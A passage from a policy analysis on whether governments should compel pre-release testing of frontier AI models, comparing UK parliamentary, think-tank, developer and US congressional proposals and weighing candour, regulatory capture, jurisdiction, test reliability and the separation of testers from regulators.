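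The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give outside evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Ministers would use the institute's evidence to set the limits, and the regulator would enforce them. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, so a formal reply is due in January 2027.

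The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had taken a similar position in July, calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when somebody identifies harm. In its view, the UK institute has built world-class skills but is "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

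Some developers now say they want compulsion too. In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by the American centre. In September, it argued for national safety rules that would include independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* noted that rich companies can afford such rules more easily than others, though OpenAI had asked for them to apply only to the largest developers.

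Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to IBTimes UK, they include risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators. Amodei also wants government to be able to block risky training, and suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

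Congress has several bills before it, which will lapse if they do not pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to compulsory testing. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without taking part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Representative Nathaniel Moran's much milder AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require developers of certain powerful models to tell the commerce secretary about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and halt other AI development until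 the country has safety regulations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

| Proposal | Power to obtain a model | Power to restrict it | Who would hold the powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons business committee | Yes, with access for independent evaluators | Pause training, prohibit deployment, suspend a service | A new regulator, separate from the UK institute |
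| Ada Lovelace Institute | Yes | Set release conditions, intervene over harm | A dedicated regulator |
| OpenAI | Yes, for mandatory tests | Rules for slowing or stopping development | The US centre, for the testing |
| Amodei | Yes, through outside testers and embedded evaluators | Block risky training | Government |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Yes | No deployment without taking part | US Department of Energy |

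All five concentrate on obtaining models and restricting them. That would partly give a regulator the power to choose the test, since a regulator that can demand verification can also decide what counts as verified. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would run its own tests. Publication gets less attention, though a regulator could obtain every model without telling buyers anything about them. None of the Commons committee's ten gaps concerns publishing test results under the developer's name, although publication accounted for much of the improvement in car safety.

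### What compulsion would add

Most obviously, the power to compel testing would give institutes access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. In September 2026, the UK institute suddenly lost a model it had expected to receive. If refusing access were an offence, ministers would also have less reason to avoid naming the companies that refuse.

A law would also treat companies alike. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of development of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. A company that waits alone gives its rivals six weeks to catch up or pull ahead. This is the same game as with testing, and a legal penalty would change it for every company at once. Anthropic loses little by supporting a delay that also binds OpenAI, which may explain why developers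 ask for rules they could follow voluntarily.

Third, the power to compel would provide a way to settle disagreements between a developer and the institute over whether a model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic say they would act on a serious warning, but each would judge for itself how serious the warning was. Under the MPs' plan, the regulator would decide. That power matters most when the evidence is mixed, because a company facing an obvious catastrophe would probably stop anyway.

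### Candour and capture

Developers might become less open with testers who could stop a launch. Xander Davies, who works at the UK institute, told The Star that companies try to fix the problems it finds and report back, and that they "actually strengthen their system with us". A company's engineers may mention a strange result over the phone because nothing bad will follow, but if the call could delay a release, the company's lawyers will want to take part.

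It is hard to say how much voluntary cooperation a power to compel would discourage. A statute could make a reluctant company provide the more formal parts of the exchange, including a copy of the model with its safeguards off, but it could not make an engineer volunteer a suspicion. Lawmakers in aviation dealt with the same difficulty by limiting how the information could be used. American law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, so a company can help investigators without contributing to a report that could be used against it in such a suit.

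Both compulsory and voluntary testing are open to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics often cite this risk as an argument against compulsory powers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", and the suspicion is reasonable when a leading developer helps design rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But an institute that loses its access if it offends a company is already under that company's influence, and a legal right of access would reduce that influence.

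The power to compel testing would not by itself make a regulator independent, since it may still rely on a company's expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, and it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. The FAA had full legal authority over the aircraft but had not properly understood that software. An AI regulator without the institute's specialists would similarly depend on developers to explain what it was approving.

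### Political direction

A government with power over models may use it for purposes other than safety. China's content rules are a clear example. The American government has tested models for security while also using its influence over access to favour American organisations. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, which claim a right to see a model first, from access for independent evaluators, whose purpose is assurance. A law that gives ministers access does not necessarily give it to independent evaluators.

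Under the British MPs' plan, a minister could loosen a limit to please an investor or an ally. The committee's safeguard is openness about who sets each limit, what evidence they use and what right others have to challenge it. This would work better if the law also required the institute to publish its findings, so that a minister who overruled the evidence had to do so in public. Voluntary testing offers no such protection, since a government can tell an institute to stop publishing without changing any law, as American officials did.

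### Companies beyond the reach of British law

The MPs acknowledge that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, as it did with medicines, but this wouldn't stop a developer from releasing the model elsewhere first. If a developer launched a model in the United States and offered it to Britain only after a 30-day test, the rest of the world would have the model throughout the test. An attacker abroad could use it to attack a British hospital before British companies could use it to defend themselves.

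A developer could also avoid compulsory testing by keeping its model out of Britain. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that handled images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a much smaller market. Britain would have more influence if it accepted tests that the EU or an American regulator required. One evaluation would then satisfy several countries, and a developer would lose more by leaving any one of them.

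The American government may resist as well. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control over AI. In July, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* had warned that Britain could lose access to critical technology "at the whim" of its partners.

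Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access and put more effort into shared testing software, checking claims about AI systems, and finding ways to trace what AI agents do. Britain could act as an honest broker in these areas because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. This work would give the institute influence that a White House request could not end, but ministers would not learn from it what the next unreleased model can do.

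These objections are strong against Britain acting alone but very weak against an American law, because the United States could require companies on its territory to submit models before anyone else receives them, including models they use only internally. Both countries can only ask to test Chinese open-weight models before release.

### Tests that may not be ready

A test that is good enough for advice may not be good enough for a ban. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the safe models, it flags 17 models, 9 of which are safe. If a flag leads to a private warning, the developers of those nine do some unnecessary checking. If it leads to a ban, nine safe models stay off the market, while the two dangerous models the test missed go on sale with the regulator's apparent approval.

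In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that laboratory evaluations of AI give only partial information, but also suggested that regulators might need the power to block unsafe releases, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. The two positions are compatible if the law makes the developer show that a model is safe and treats the government institute's test as one piece of evidence. A regulator could then refuse a model because the developer's case was weak, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

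The power to compel testing would also make it harder to keep test questions secret. A company that could not launch a model because of a test would want to see the questions, and a court might let it. Parliament could let independent experts inspect them in confidence, but the company would then be contesting evidence it had never seen.

These problems apply much more to restricting a model than to getting access to one. An evaluator with an imperfect test can still learn something useful from access, and better tests are difficult to develop without it. Parliament could therefore compel access and incident reports now, and postpone pass marks until the testing methods are reliable enough to support them. Until then, an institute might find a serious danger in a model that no one has the power to stop, so even an early law would need some emergency power for clear cases.

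### Separating the tester from the regulator

The MPs would keep the UK institute as a scientific body and give enforcement to someone else. Congress made a similar choice in 1974, when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent, because an investigator may have to find the regulator at fault. An AI regulator that had cleared a model would likewise be a poor judge of why the model later caused harm.

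Keeping the body that collects information separate from the one that can punish also protects candour. In 1975 the FAA asked American pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, and promised leniency. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. The next year NASA, which had no power over pilots, began collecting the reports. It removes names before passing on the lessons, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

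The UK institute could take NASA's role, since developers already talk to it. Its staff would also avoid judging their own advice, the conflict of interest that compromised the fire-testers before Grenfell. Its scientists could keep revising their methods every few months while the regulator worked at the slower pace that hearings and appeals require.

The EU gave both evaluation and enforcement to the AI Office, which has advantages too. Staff who find a danger can begin proceedings without having to persuade a second body. Splitting the two jobs risks making permanent the gap between identifying a risk and preventing it, which the Ada Lovelace Institute criticizes. A separate regulator would also need enough specialists to understand the institute's findings, and the two bodies would compete for the same few people.

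Much depends on what the institute must report to the regulator. If it reported everything, developers would soon treat it as part of the regulator, but if it could withhold whatever it chose, the regulator might learn of a danger only after release. Under a rule like the one for pilots, which falls between the two, the institute could keep ordinary faults confidential while the developer fixed them. It would have to report any fault the developer refused to fix before launch, and any finding above a danger level that ministers had published in advance. Developers would then know, before handing over a model, which findings could prevent its release.
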